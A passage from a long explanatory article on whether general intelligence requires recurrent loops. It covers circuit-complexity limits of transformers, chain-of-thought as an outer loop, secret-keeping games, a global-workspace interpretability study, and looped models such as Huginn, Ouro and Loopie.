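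None of these workarounds is useful unless training can find it. A theorem that a network of a certain depth can solve a problem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that many small adjustments will lead to them. Mozer and colleagues cite work in which trained transformers learned efficient shortcuts, including tree-like ways of combining updates. In other experiments, networks learned methods that worked only at the lengths they had been trained on. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027; preprint November 2026) describes a transformer that reversed strings of 40 symbols without error but was no better than chance by length 50. Reversing a string needs hardly any serial depth, so this was a failure of learning rather than a limit on what the network could compute.

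Loops don't guarantee success either. He and Wu report that LSTMs, a widely used type of recurrent network, were trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and also failed on longer ones, even when the task was only to repeat the string. A loop gives a network more steps, but the network must still learn a rule that uses them well.

The remaining case for recurrence is mostly about efficiency. Models that write out intermediate text can pass a result from their top layer back to the bottom, which adds to what they can compute. Mozer and colleagues accept this, but consider it wasteful for inferences that people make without noticing, such as working out which kind of bank a story is about. Loops would then be a practical advantage, or at most a practical requirement, and only experiments can determine how much more efficient they make a model.

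### Does general intelligence require Turing completeness?

The undated essay *(Train Time) Recurrence as a necessary condition for General Intelligence* makes a much stronger claim, that general intelligence requires a Turing-complete architecture. A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that follows a finite table of rules and reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The essay's next premise is that Turing completeness requires unbounded recurrence, so that a program can call itself as many times as it needs to.

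The essay grants that language models pass this test while generating text, but argues that they fail it during training. In training, developers supply the intermediate steps, and the model learns to get from each one to the next in a single pass. According to the essay, a model that learned from worked examples of bubble sort, a slow way to put a list in order, would never arrive at merge sort, a faster way that works by calling itself. The essay concludes that recurrence has to be part of the architecture during training as well.

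If "Turing complete" has its strict meaning, the first premise rules out human beings. A brain has a finite number of neurons and a finite lifetime, so it cannot store an unlimited tape or run a program forever. The same is true of every physical computer. People are generally intelligent without unlimited memory, so unbounded recurrence cannot be required in principle.

Even if general intelligence required feedback loops, that would not exclude feedforward networks that take their own output as input. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a proof that transformers with limited precision can simulate any Turing machine if they can generate unlimited intermediate text. A single pass through a fixed stack of layers cannot do this, but people don't rely on a single pass for long problems.

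The claim about training is harder to assess, because it concerns what a model will discover rather than what it can compute. One of the essay's predictions has already failed. The essay says a model trained on more proofs "will never learn a new way to prove theorems", and gives the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, as examples of what current methods cannot reach. Aaronson lists an AI proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, among the results of November 2026. The proof of VP ≠ VNP also took an unexpected route. Fortnow explains that it uses essentially no algebraic geometry, which the best-known programme for attacking such problems relied on.

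How much these proofs count against the essay's view of architecture depends on how the models were built and trained. Training does not always supply the intermediate steps. Developers can give a model problems with checkable solutions, let it write its own steps, and reward it for correct solutions, so the training can favour a method that nobody showed it.

### What the theorems show about finite brains

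The TC0 theorem covers a single pass through a fixed stack of layers, so it does not describe a brain at work. If each stage of processing takes 10 to 15 milliseconds, as in the ventral stream, an hour of thought has room for 240,000 to 360,000 successive stages. Because that number is finite, unrolling could in theory turn the hour into a feedforward network, but the network would need a layer for every stage.

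People also seem to learn rules that don't depend on length. A child who has learned to add short numbers can add much longer ones, given time and paper. He and Wu try to explain how a finite brain could do this, and their answer depends on what a learner looks at when it decides what to do.

They compare two ways to reverse a string. One learner stores each symbol under its position, so after training on strings of up to 40 symbols it has learned nothing about position 41. The other has a counter that goes up by one when it receives a symbol and down by one when it outputs one. Before outputting a symbol, it looks up the symbol it received when the counter last had its current value. It uses only whether two counter values match, not the values themselves. This learner can face only eight situations, all of which occur in strings of two symbols, so a string of 500 symbols contains no new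 ones.

A finite brain cannot count up forever, so He and Wu build their counter from cycles. A ring with 3 states and a ring with 4 states, moving together, return to their starting point only after 12 moves. Rings of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 states take 2,310 moves but need only 28 units in total. He and Wu relate these rings to grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around.

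They prove that within the range of its cycles, such a machine behaves exactly as it would with an unlimited counter. Beyond that range, it confuses moments that are one full cycle apart. For a string of n random bits and a range of L, they predict that the share of correct answers in reversal is

(L + ½(n − L)) / n, for n > L.

With L = 2,310 and a string twice as long, the machine would get 75% right, because it answers the first half correctly and is right half the time on the second. With an unlimited counter and enough time, the same design could run any Turing machine, but a finite counter limits it to those whose tape fits within the counter's range.

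He and Wu also built the machine. After they trained it on strings of at most five symbols and then added larger cycles, it reversed a string of a million symbols without error. They had designed the memory from their theory, and training shaped only the controller, which decides how to move the counters. The result shows that a finite system can learn a rule that works far beyond its training examples, but it doesn't show that brains learn this way.

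If they are right, a general intelligence needs a rule that stays the same as problems get longer and enough memory for the problem at hand, but neither has to be unlimited. Their controller is recurrent, since each of its states depends on the one before. But cycles can also help a transformer. He and Wu cite transformers that mark positions with rotations of periods 5, 7, 11 and 13 and copy strings of up to 5,005 symbols, the product of the four periods.

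## Feedback through generated text in language models

In a 2023 podcast interview, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said language models had completely surprised him because signals in them travel in only one direction. He had long considered loops central to the mind, and his book *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007) is about how they give rise to a self. He said he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of a one-way network, and concluded that he had been naive.

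Hofstadter's description is right for a single pass through the network, but it leaves out the outer loop, in which each token the model writes becomes part of the next input. Although the network itself has no loops, it forms a recurrent system together with its growing text. The system's capabilities depend on how much information the loop carries.

### What travels round the loop

Suppose a model has to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and writes out its steps. When the program picks the token *21*, it discards the scores of all the other tokens and passes only the vector for *21* back to the model's first layer.

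The model can also use some of its earlier activations, because the key-value cache stores the vectors that attention needs for each position and layer. But as with the meaning of "bank" in the story about Fred, a result can come too late for the lower layers. If the model calculates 21 at layer 30 and doesn't write it down, later positions can use the result only from layer 31 upwards, which leaves few layers for the multiplication. If the model writes *21*, the next pass can use it from the first layer.

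The cache holds no information beyond the text, as Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) explain in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*. The tokens and the fixed weights determine its contents, so a program could delete the cache and rebuild it from the text. The only random step is picking a token. Looking up cached activations therefore avoids repeated computation but cannot preserve a random choice that the model never wrote down.

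### From one pass to polynomial time

Writing out intermediate steps lets a model get past the limit that its fixed number of layers puts on a single pass. In the five-cups problem, a model can write the new order of the cups after every swap. Each pass then applies one swap to the latest order, which takes the same few layers no matter how many swaps came before.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that slightly idealised transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P if they may write polynomially many intermediate tokens. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

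One half of the proof shows that the transformer can imitate a Turing machine. Each token records one move of the machine: the symbol it wrote, the direction it moved and its new state. To make the next move, the transformer adds up the past moves to find the machine's place on the tape, then looks up the last symbol written there. The other half shows that a computer can run polynomially many passes of the transformer in polynomial time, since each pass takes polynomial time.

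The gain depends on the number of steps. Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, explain why a number of steps proportional to log n, for an input of length n, keeps a transformer within TC0, the class that limits a single pass. If each step is a choice between two tokens, 20 steps allow only about a million different texts. A wide circuit can try all of these texts at once, so generating the tokens one at a time doesn't solve any problem the circuit couldn't.

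Written steps are also slow because a model writes one token at a time. Xu and Sato show that the number of steps it needs therefore grows with the total number of operations in a calculation. Following a million swaps in text takes about a million steps, whereas a tree that combines the swaps in pairs needs only 20 levels.

Like the theorems about single passes, the result shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training will find them. It still rules out one argument for internal loops, because a transformer that writes enough intermediate text can, in principle, solve any problem that a conventional computer can feasibly solve.

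### About 17 bits per token

A common objection is that the loop through text is too narrow. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token can carry at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, while the vector it replaces contains thousands of numbers. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which proposes compressing the material that AI agents read into vectors, compares the two capacities. For n tokens from a vocabulary of size V, and for m vectors with d usable numbers that can each take B distinguishable values, they are

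C(text) = n · log₂ V and C(vectors) = m · d · log₂ B.

If a vector has 4,000 usable numbers and each can take 16 values (4 bits), its capacity is 4,000 × 4 = 16,000 bits, the most that 960 tokens can carry. Real text carries less than this maximum because earlier words make many later ones predictable.

Attention lets later positions in a language model look up whole vectors from earlier ones. Only the path back to the lower layers is limited to a single token. *Tyler* (2026), which proposes letting models insert vectors as well as words into their own input, overlooks attention when it claims that every reasoning state has to pass through a vocabulary token before it can influence what follows.

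A step may also need to pass on much less information than a vector can hold. The result 21 takes up a tiny part of a vector's capacity, and one token conveys it exactly. A model can write more tokens when it has more to pass on, and a thousand tokens can carry up to 16,600 bits. The narrow loop is a serious handicap only when a step produces a large result that the lower layers need and that is hard to put into words.

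### Keeping a secret number

Some researchers have looked for the missing internal state with guessing games. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. They then asked whether it was one particular number, using a fresh conversation for each question and running 200 trials per number. If a player picks a number and answers honestly, the ten probabilities of "yes" must add up to 1.

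For seven of the models the sum was 0, because they never answered yes. One version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had a sum of 1.085, mostly because it said yes to the number 7. But its sum was 2.18 when there were three numbers to choose from and 0.08 when there were twenty, so the value close to 1 was probably a coincidence.

ChatGPT's voice mode has the same weakness. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows with it. In this game, the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and, after each guess, tells the player how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. In every game, the assistant said it had picked a number, then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the player guessed 73685, it replied that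 only two digits were in the right place.

The models lacked a private place to write the number down. Their failures do not show that a token carries too little information, because one token can carry more than the 3.3 bits needed for a number from 1 to 10, or the 14.7 bits needed for a choice among the 27,216 possible numbers in Bulls and Cows.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turn this into a theorem. In hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. Their argument runs:

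1. The model's reply depends only on the public conversation and the latest guess.
2. While the word is still secret, at least two words fit the conversation.
3. Some guess requires a different reply for each of these words.
4. The model has the same information in both cases, so its replies have the same probabilities.
5. It therefore cannot be certain to reply correctly in both cases.

The proof assumes the model could have chosen either word. A model that always chose *jazz* after the same opening would not need to remember it, because it could work it out again on every turn. So the theorem rules out remembering a free choice, but a model could still play consistently with a word determined by the conversation.

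Baldelli and colleagues then tested what a private place to write would change. After four turns of hangman, they split each game into several copies. In one copy they asked the model for its word, and in the others they asked whether the word was one of five candidates that all fitted the game so far. The model passed if it said yes only to the word it had named. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed:

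| What the model could read | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public conversation | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Also its hidden reasoning from earlier turns | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Also a short private note, rewritten every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

The private note was typically shorter than 100 tokens. All three conditions used the same networks, with no internal loop added, so the text loop was enough once part of it was private and lasted between turns. Many products discard a model's hidden reasoning after each turn, but Kocakir and Ugurdag report that newer Claude models keep it by default and that OpenAI lets developers keep it.

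Private text did not prevent every failure. When the models played a patient with a secret illness, Qwen3 32B passed at most 20% of the tests, even with a note. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o in a game of yes-or-no questions about a secret object. They reminded it of the object at every question and gave it the correct rankings of objects by size, weight and other properties, but it still contradicted itself before the 250th question in 72.5% of the games. They attribute most of the contradictions to the lack of a lasting internal state, but the model did not have to remember anything in this version of the game.

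A host can even play Bulls and Cows perfectly without a secret number. On each turn it can work out which numbers still fit all its previous answers, choose one at random and reply as if that had been the secret all along. In simulations by Kocakir and Ugurdag, players needed an average of 5.92 guesses against both this kind of host and an honest one. But the host without a secret has to check the entire history every turn, while an honest host makes only one comparison. A lasting private state therefore saves a lot of computation in this game, but the game can be played without it.

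### A workspace inside a single pass

Global workspace theory is one account of how a person can hold a number in mind without writing it down. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain consists of many specialised processors, for vision, language, movement and so on, that mostly work separately. In his theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. The workspace holds very little at a time, and loops between distant brain areas keep its contents active.

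In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar arrangement in the company's Claude models, which have no such loops. They started from the idea that people can usually put the contents of their workspace into words, so they looked for activations that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later.

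Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures what would happen if an activation changed slightly. Let h(ℓ, t) be the vector at layer ℓ and position t. A small change to it alters the final-layer vectors at the same position and at later ones, and a table called the Jacobian lists the size of every such effect. The researchers averaged these tables over positions and over a thousand texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

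Multiplying an activation vector by J(ℓ) estimates its typical effect on the final layer, and the model's last step converts the result into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce. Averaging over texts removes effects specific to one text.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed *spider* in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced only the *spider* component of the activations with *ant*, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

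A workspace should also make the same content available for different purposes. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question, such as those about a country's capital, language or continent. The answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because the lens does not capture how the model represents small numbers.

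Routine processing seems to bypass the workspace. After *Spanish* was replaced with *French* there, the model was given a Spanish passage and asked to name an author who wrote in that language. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

A model can carry out successive steps in successive layers, much as a loop carries them out over time. When Opus 4.5 was asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without written steps, the top lens reading was 21 about 71% of the way up the layers, 42 about eight percentage points higher, and 49 only near the top. All three results fit into one pass, but almost no layers remained for a fourth.

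Another experiment shows how much information attention can carry from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Researchers added a component representing lightning to a model's activations while it read a user's message, and later asked whether it detected an implanted thought. In most trials it named the right concept. The text never mentioned lightning, so the information must have come from the stored activations. Switching off the 1% of attention heads (separate units of attention) that best relay such content cut correct reports from 54% to 9%. Without the researchers' intervention, the stored activations would contain only what follows from the text.

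Written reasoning partly replaces the workspace. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the workspace's ten strongest components at each position, across a wide band of layers, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. With those components removed, the model did much better on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They think it was writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold in its activations.

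They rely on unrolling the recurrence for computations that fit within the model's layers. Longer computations need the text loop, which allows unlimited serial processing but imposes "a significant bandwidth constraint" at every token. The human workspace can develop a thought over many cycles without putting it into words. But a model has less need to keep information active, because attention gives it access to its whole input, while human working memory loses its contents within seconds.

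The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and the components it finds account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. The study also comes from the company that makes the models, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated part of it on a model with public weights for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

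### What the missing loops might matter for

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, in which long-range connections in the cortex keep the workspace active. In their invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), they call the Anthropic study a landmark and accept that Claude's workspace resembles the human one in many of its functions, but they count Claude's lack of self-sustaining recurrent activity as a key difference.

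A brain stays active even when nothing happens around it, and this activity has patterns that sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury disrupt. A transformer computes only when a program runs it on some input, so it cannot reproduce those patterns. Dehaene and Naccache add that, at first sight, a transformer also lacks the kind of strange loop that Hofstadter thought a system needs to model itself and develop a self.

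They then give two reasons why the difference may be smaller than it looks. First, successive layers carry out successive steps, as in the arithmetic example, and may therefore imitate how brain activity develops over time. Second, as long as a model keeps producing tokens, its output links its present state to its past and future states. A model that is simply asked to talk to itself produces a stream of words that they cautiously compare to a wandering mind.

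They also proposed testing whether the workspace links events separated in time. In people and other animals, linking two events a second or two apart seems to require conscious access, while linking events that overlap does not. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, such as *violin* and then *river*, with unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, removing the workspace impaired the prediction when there was a long gap but not when the two words were adjacent. If this holds up, a feedforward network can do by other means what the theory attributes to sustained activity in the brain.

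Dehaene and Naccache's objection concerns consciousness and has less force for general intelligence. A system that computes only when a program runs it can still solve a long problem if the program keeps running it. Missing loops would limit its intelligence only if the layers, stored activations and written text together could not substitute for them, or could do so only with enormous resources.

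### Evidence from performance

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) gave three small open models the same questions with and without room for a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. The models had 7, 8 and 32 billion weights, and none had a hidden reasoning phase. On two sets of mathematics problems, the chain of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. The largest model, for example, went from 39.9% to 93.8% on school word problems. On two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge, the gain was between 0 and 4.6 points.

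Accuracy fell as problems needed more steps in a row when models did not write out their steps, but stayed roughly the same when they did. One would expect this if the text loop supplies the depth that a single pass lacks. Training may explain some of the gain, since models learn from many worked solutions and few bare answers. The high scores on the knowledge questions may also partly reflect answers the models had seen in training. More text did not always help, and the smallest model's score on a programming test fell by 28.7 points.

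The AI proofs of 2026, including those of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, involve far longer reasoning than school problems. If ordinary transformers produced them by writing and rereading text, research mathematics does not require loops inside the network. But we cannot tell from a finished proof what kind of network found it. The network might have run the same layers several times for each token, or passed vectors instead of words from one step to the next. Other programs might have checked its attempts and sent back the errors, which would add a loop outside the network. Leading laboratories rarely publish such details about their best models.

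The proofs are therefore strong evidence against the view that no AI system can reason deeply, but only weak evidence against the view that deep reasoning needs internal loops. A lesser achievement by a model of known design is better evidence on whether those loops are needed. The models in Kurtulush's experiment are standard transformers, and Gurnee and colleagues describe the workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as operating within a single feedforward pass. These models reason through many steps with no recurrence except the text loop, although none of the experiments tested them on a problem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis.

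Mathematics also suits this loop unusually well. A proof consists of short, exact statements that a mathematician or a model can write down and build on later without losing anything. A mental image of a crumpled cloth, or a plan for folding it, is much harder to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the human workspace holds such images and intended movements as well as words, and they predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual part of their own workspace.

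## Language models built with internal loops

A loop inside the network lets a model reuse an intermediate result without first putting it into words. This is one reason Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a language model with such loops in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). They hope it will capture spatial thinking, physical intuition and movement planning.

Engineers can add loops in two ways. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times on the same input before it produces each token. Other designs carry a state from each position in the text to the next, as the recurrent networks of the 1990s did.

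### Repeating layers and carrying a state

A transformer that runs its 8 layers four times applies 32 layers of computation to each token with the weights of only 8. This helps with problems that need many steps in a row, but Mozer and colleagues point out that it does not let the model track a state through an unlimited number of updates. All positions go through the first loop together, then the second, and so on, so each update still moves the state to a later layer. If the model applies the updates one at a time, it runs out of layers after at most 32 updates, compared with 8 without looping.

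Carrying a state along the text removes this limit, because every new token adds another step, but it slows training. A transformer trains quickly because the whole text is known in advance, so the program can process all positions at once. If position 1,000 depends on the finished state from position 999, the program has to work through the text in order, which leaves much of a modern chip idle. Mozer and colleagues suggest training an ordinary transformer first and adding the recurrence late, or updating the state once per sentence rather than once per token.

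State-space models keep training fast by restricting how the state can change. In a simple version, each number h in the state follows the rule

h ← a·h + b,

where a and b depend on the new token but not on h. Two updates of this kind combine into one. Applying h ← 2h + 1 and then h ← 3h + 4 gives h ← 6h + 7. The program can therefore combine all the updates in pairs, as in the tree for the five cups. The restriction also limits what the model can track, and according to Mozer and colleagues, most state-space models with linear updates can compute no more than an ordinary transformer.

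A modified version of DeltaNet is an exception. DeltaNet's state is a table of numbers, and each token removes a fraction β of what the table holds in one direction before writing something new there. Originally β lay between 0 and 1. The modified version allows β to go up to 2, where the removal reverses the sign of what was stored in that direction. This is enough to swap two stored values. For example, 3 and 7 have an average of 5 and a difference of −4, and keeping the average while reversing the difference gives 7 and 3. These updates can also be combined in pairs, so training can still run in parallel. Mozer and colleagues report that the modified DeltaNet can compute more than a standard transformer, and that related designs are competitive with transformers at language modelling. But any model that can process the whole text in parallel is restricted in how it updates its state.

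### Huginn and Ouro

Huginn, the model that Geiping and colleagues built, has 3.5 billion weights but only eight layers. It predicts a token as follows:

1. Two layers, called the prelude, turn the text into vectors e.
2. The program fills a state s with random numbers.
3. A core of four layers computes a new state from e and the old state, s(i) = core(e, s(i−1)), and repeats this r times.
4. Two more layers, called the coda, turn the last state into a probability for every token.

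With 32 loops, the unrolled network has 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The number of loops varied randomly during training, averaging about 32, so that the model would work with more or fewer loops. To save memory, the training program calculated weight changes from only the last eight loops.

Two full-scale training runs failed before the third succeeded. In the first, the state became identical for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and predicted text equally well with one loop or 32. For the third, the team changed how the network rescales its activations and made the training steps smaller. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, later traced a common form of instability to the factor that multiplies the old state in each loop. If this factor exceeds 1, the state can grow with every loop, just as activity tripled on each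 trip around the ring of three neurons. Keeping the factor below 1 made training stable.

The finished Huginn solved up to 42% of a set of school word problems with 32 loops when it wrote out its steps, and none with one loop. A model trained to use about 32 loops will do badly with one, so Geiping and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical model that passed through the core only once. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved 10.2% of the problems and the single-pass model 2.2%. The gap was proportionally smaller on questions about scientific facts (81% against 73%). But the single-pass model did only a small fraction of the computation, so the comparison cannot show whether using the same computation for extra layers would have worked better.

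The loops also did not replace written reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found little evidence of a hidden chain of thought in Huginn's states, and the model was much more accurate on word problems when it wrote out its steps.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Their model, Ouro, repeats its entire stack of layers. The larger of its two versions has 2.6 billion weights in 48 layers and runs them four times. It can predict the next token after any loop, and a small component called the exit gate estimates whether it should stop there. If the gate gives stopping probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three loops, the overall probability of stopping is 0.2 at the first loop, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 at the second, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 at the third, and the remaining 0.2 at the fourth. In use, the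 model stops once the running total of these probabilities reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would stop after the second loop, where the total is 0.6.

Training scored the predictions after every loop and weighted the scores by these probabilities, and an extra term kept the gate from always choosing the last loop. Ouro started with eight loops, but training was unstable, so the team cut them to four.

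After training on 7.7 trillion tokens, the larger Ouro model scored 90.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary transformer with about three times as many weights, scored 62.3%. On a broad test of knowledge, Ouro scored slightly lower, at 74.6% against 76.6%. In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per weight, but that looped models were better at combining facts. This makes sense if the number of facts a model can store depends on how many weights it has, while its ability to combine them depends on how many steps of computation it performs.

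Ouro's scores show that loops can reduce the number of weights a model needs. Four passes through 2.6 billion weights take about as much computation as one pass through 10.4 billion, so the scores are not evidence that loops also reduce computation. The two models were also trained on different data.

### The value of one more loop

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compared models that do the same amount of work per token. Their ordinary transformers had 20 different layers. The looped ones had two layers at the start, two at the end and a middle block that ran two, four or eight times. The block had eight, four or two layers, so that every token still went through 20 layers in total. From 116 training runs, they fitted the formula

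L = E + A · (N_once + r^φ · N_rec)^−α + B · D^−β.

L is the error in predicting new text, and D is the number of training tokens. N_once is the number of weights that each token uses once, N_rec is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of loops. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The most important is φ, the recurrence-equivalence exponent, which would be 1 if running one block four times were as good as having four different blocks, and 0 if repeating the block added nothing. The best fit was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

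An ordinary model with 20 layers of 50 million weights each has a billion weights in total. The version with four loops has 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 layers, or 400 million weights, plus about 10 million that feed the input into each loop, for a total of about 410 million. Running the middle block four times multiplies its effective size by 4^0.46 ≈ 1.89, so the model performs like an ordinary one with 4 + 4 × 1.89 ≈ 11.6 layers, or about 580 million weights. But each token still goes through 4 + 4 × 4 = 20 layers, so training takes as much compute as it does for the ordinary model with a billion weights.

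The exponent depends on how engineers build and train the loops. Calculating weight changes from only the later loops, a shortcut similar to Huginn's, lowered it to 0.38. Passing two parallel states between loops, a method called hyperconnections, raised it to 0.65. At that exponent, the same four-loop model would be equivalent to a model with about 690 million weights.

A model's errors in predicting text may also be a poor guide to how well it reasons. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports that accuracy on simple reasoning tasks rose 1.19 times as steeply with depth when the depth came from loops as when it came from new layers. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on such tasks or on mathematical word problems, but their models may have been too small to show one.

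### Equal time and equal operations

In July 2026, a looped model called Loopie beat an ordinary transformer that took the same time to train. Loopie, described by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Loop the Loopies!*, runs each layer twice before moving on to the next. It is a mixture of experts, a network whose layers contain many alternative blocks of neurons and send each token through only a few. Loopie has 20 billion weights and uses 2 billion per token, while the ordinary model has 30 billion and uses 3 billion. Loopie overtook the ordinary model on the average of eight benchmarks after about 600 billion training tokens, and was still ahead when the comparison ended at 800 billion. Smaller looped models also beat ordinary ones at each of four sizes.

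The number of operations in such a network is roughly proportional to the number of layers, the square of their width and the number of loops. Compared with the ordinary model, Loopie needs

(27 × 2,304² × 2) / (48 × 2,048² × 1) ≈ 1.42

times as many operations per token. It trained just as fast because it has fewer separate layers. A training program has to keep activations in memory until it has worked out the weight changes, and in this setup the amount depended on the number of separate layers rather than on how often they ran. The memory saved let each chip process twice as many examples at once, which made better use of its arithmetic units.

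The number of operations depends only on the network and the amount of data, while measured time also depends on memory, chips and software. Loopie's advantage is real for a laboratory that rents chips by the hour, because it pays for time. The advantage is weaker evidence that the loop itself helps, because the 42% of extra operations may explain some of the gain. The result also does not contradict Schwethelm and colleagues, who kept the number of operations equal and did not test mixtures of experts.

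Two larger studies from the autumn of 2026 support a limited role for loops. In nearly 600 training runs without mixtures of experts, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, found that ordinary transformers made the best use of a fixed number of operations, with two loops close behind. A two-loop model with 344 million weights did slightly better than an ordinary one with 471 million, and needed 8% more computation to train. Their formula lets the value of looping level off. The table compares it with the earlier formula, giving the number of different blocks that one repeated block is worth:

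| Loops | Cost in blocks | Value by Schwethelm and colleagues' formula | Value by Xiong and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

By Xiong and colleagues' formula, even infinitely many loops would be equivalent to only about three blocks. The two teams' estimates differ at two loops even though their networks and training methods were similar, so the exact values may be unreliable. In both formulas, each further loop takes as much computation as the last but adds less benefit.

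Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, also found a ceiling, but it was higher for mixtures of experts, perhaps because a token can pass through different experts on each loop. Their looped model with 1.3 billion weights matched an ordinary model with 2.9 billion on reasoning benchmarks when both were trained with the same amount of computation, though the looped model needed more computation to run.

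Loops are most attractive when something other than computation, such as a phone's memory, limits the model's size. Prairie and colleagues found that, for a model of fixed size, developers should use extra computation to increase loops and data together. But when the model runs, each loop delays every token and, with standard methods, adds another set of stored activations, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains. Schwethelm and colleagues estimate that running a full-sized middle block eight times would cut the number of texts that one large chip can handle at once from 105 to 16.

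### Two small puzzle solvers

In 2025, two very small recurrent networks beat much larger language models on puzzles. The first, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), has 27 million weights and combines a fast network with a slow one, a design based on the different speeds at which brain areas work. The fast network updates its state several times, the slow network updates once using the result, and the fast one starts again with this new guidance. An outer loop repeats the whole process, starting each run from the state where the last one ended, and training corrects the weights after every run.

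The model learned from about 1,000 examples of each type of puzzle. It solved hard Sudokus almost perfectly and found the shortest paths through large mazes, while the language models in the comparison solved none of the Sudokus or mazes. On ARC-AGI-1, which requires inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, it scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on the Sudokus. Their performance improved with depth but not width, as one would expect of a task with many dependent steps, but even very deep transformers remained far from perfect.

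ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, examined the model in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). On hidden puzzles, the model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Replacing the fast and slow networks with a transformer of similar size made little difference. Much of the performance came from the outer loop, especially its use during training. ARC Prize also found that the model learned little from other puzzles and mostly memorised solutions to the specific ones in the evaluation. The outer loop is a form of recurrence, so these findings are evidence against the brain-inspired hierarchy more than against loops.

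The Tiny Recursive Model dispenses with the hierarchy of separate networks. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, used a single network with two layers and 7 million weights, and reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) gives its updates as

z_L ← f(z_L, z_H + x), repeated several times, and then z_H ← f(z_H, z_L),

where x is the puzzle, z_L and z_H are two states, and f is the same network each time.

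Later tests suggest that these loops contributed less to the scores than it first appeared. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the model reached most of its final accuracy at the first recursion step. Taking a vote among 1,000 attempts on altered versions of each puzzle added almost 11 percentage points. The model also receives a label that identifies each puzzle, and replacing this label with a blank or random one reduced its accuracy to zero. It had learned to solve particular puzzles from their examples and could not apply a general skill to new ones. Both models show that a small network can do a lot by reusing its weights, but neither is evidence about general intelligence.

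### A workspace in looped models

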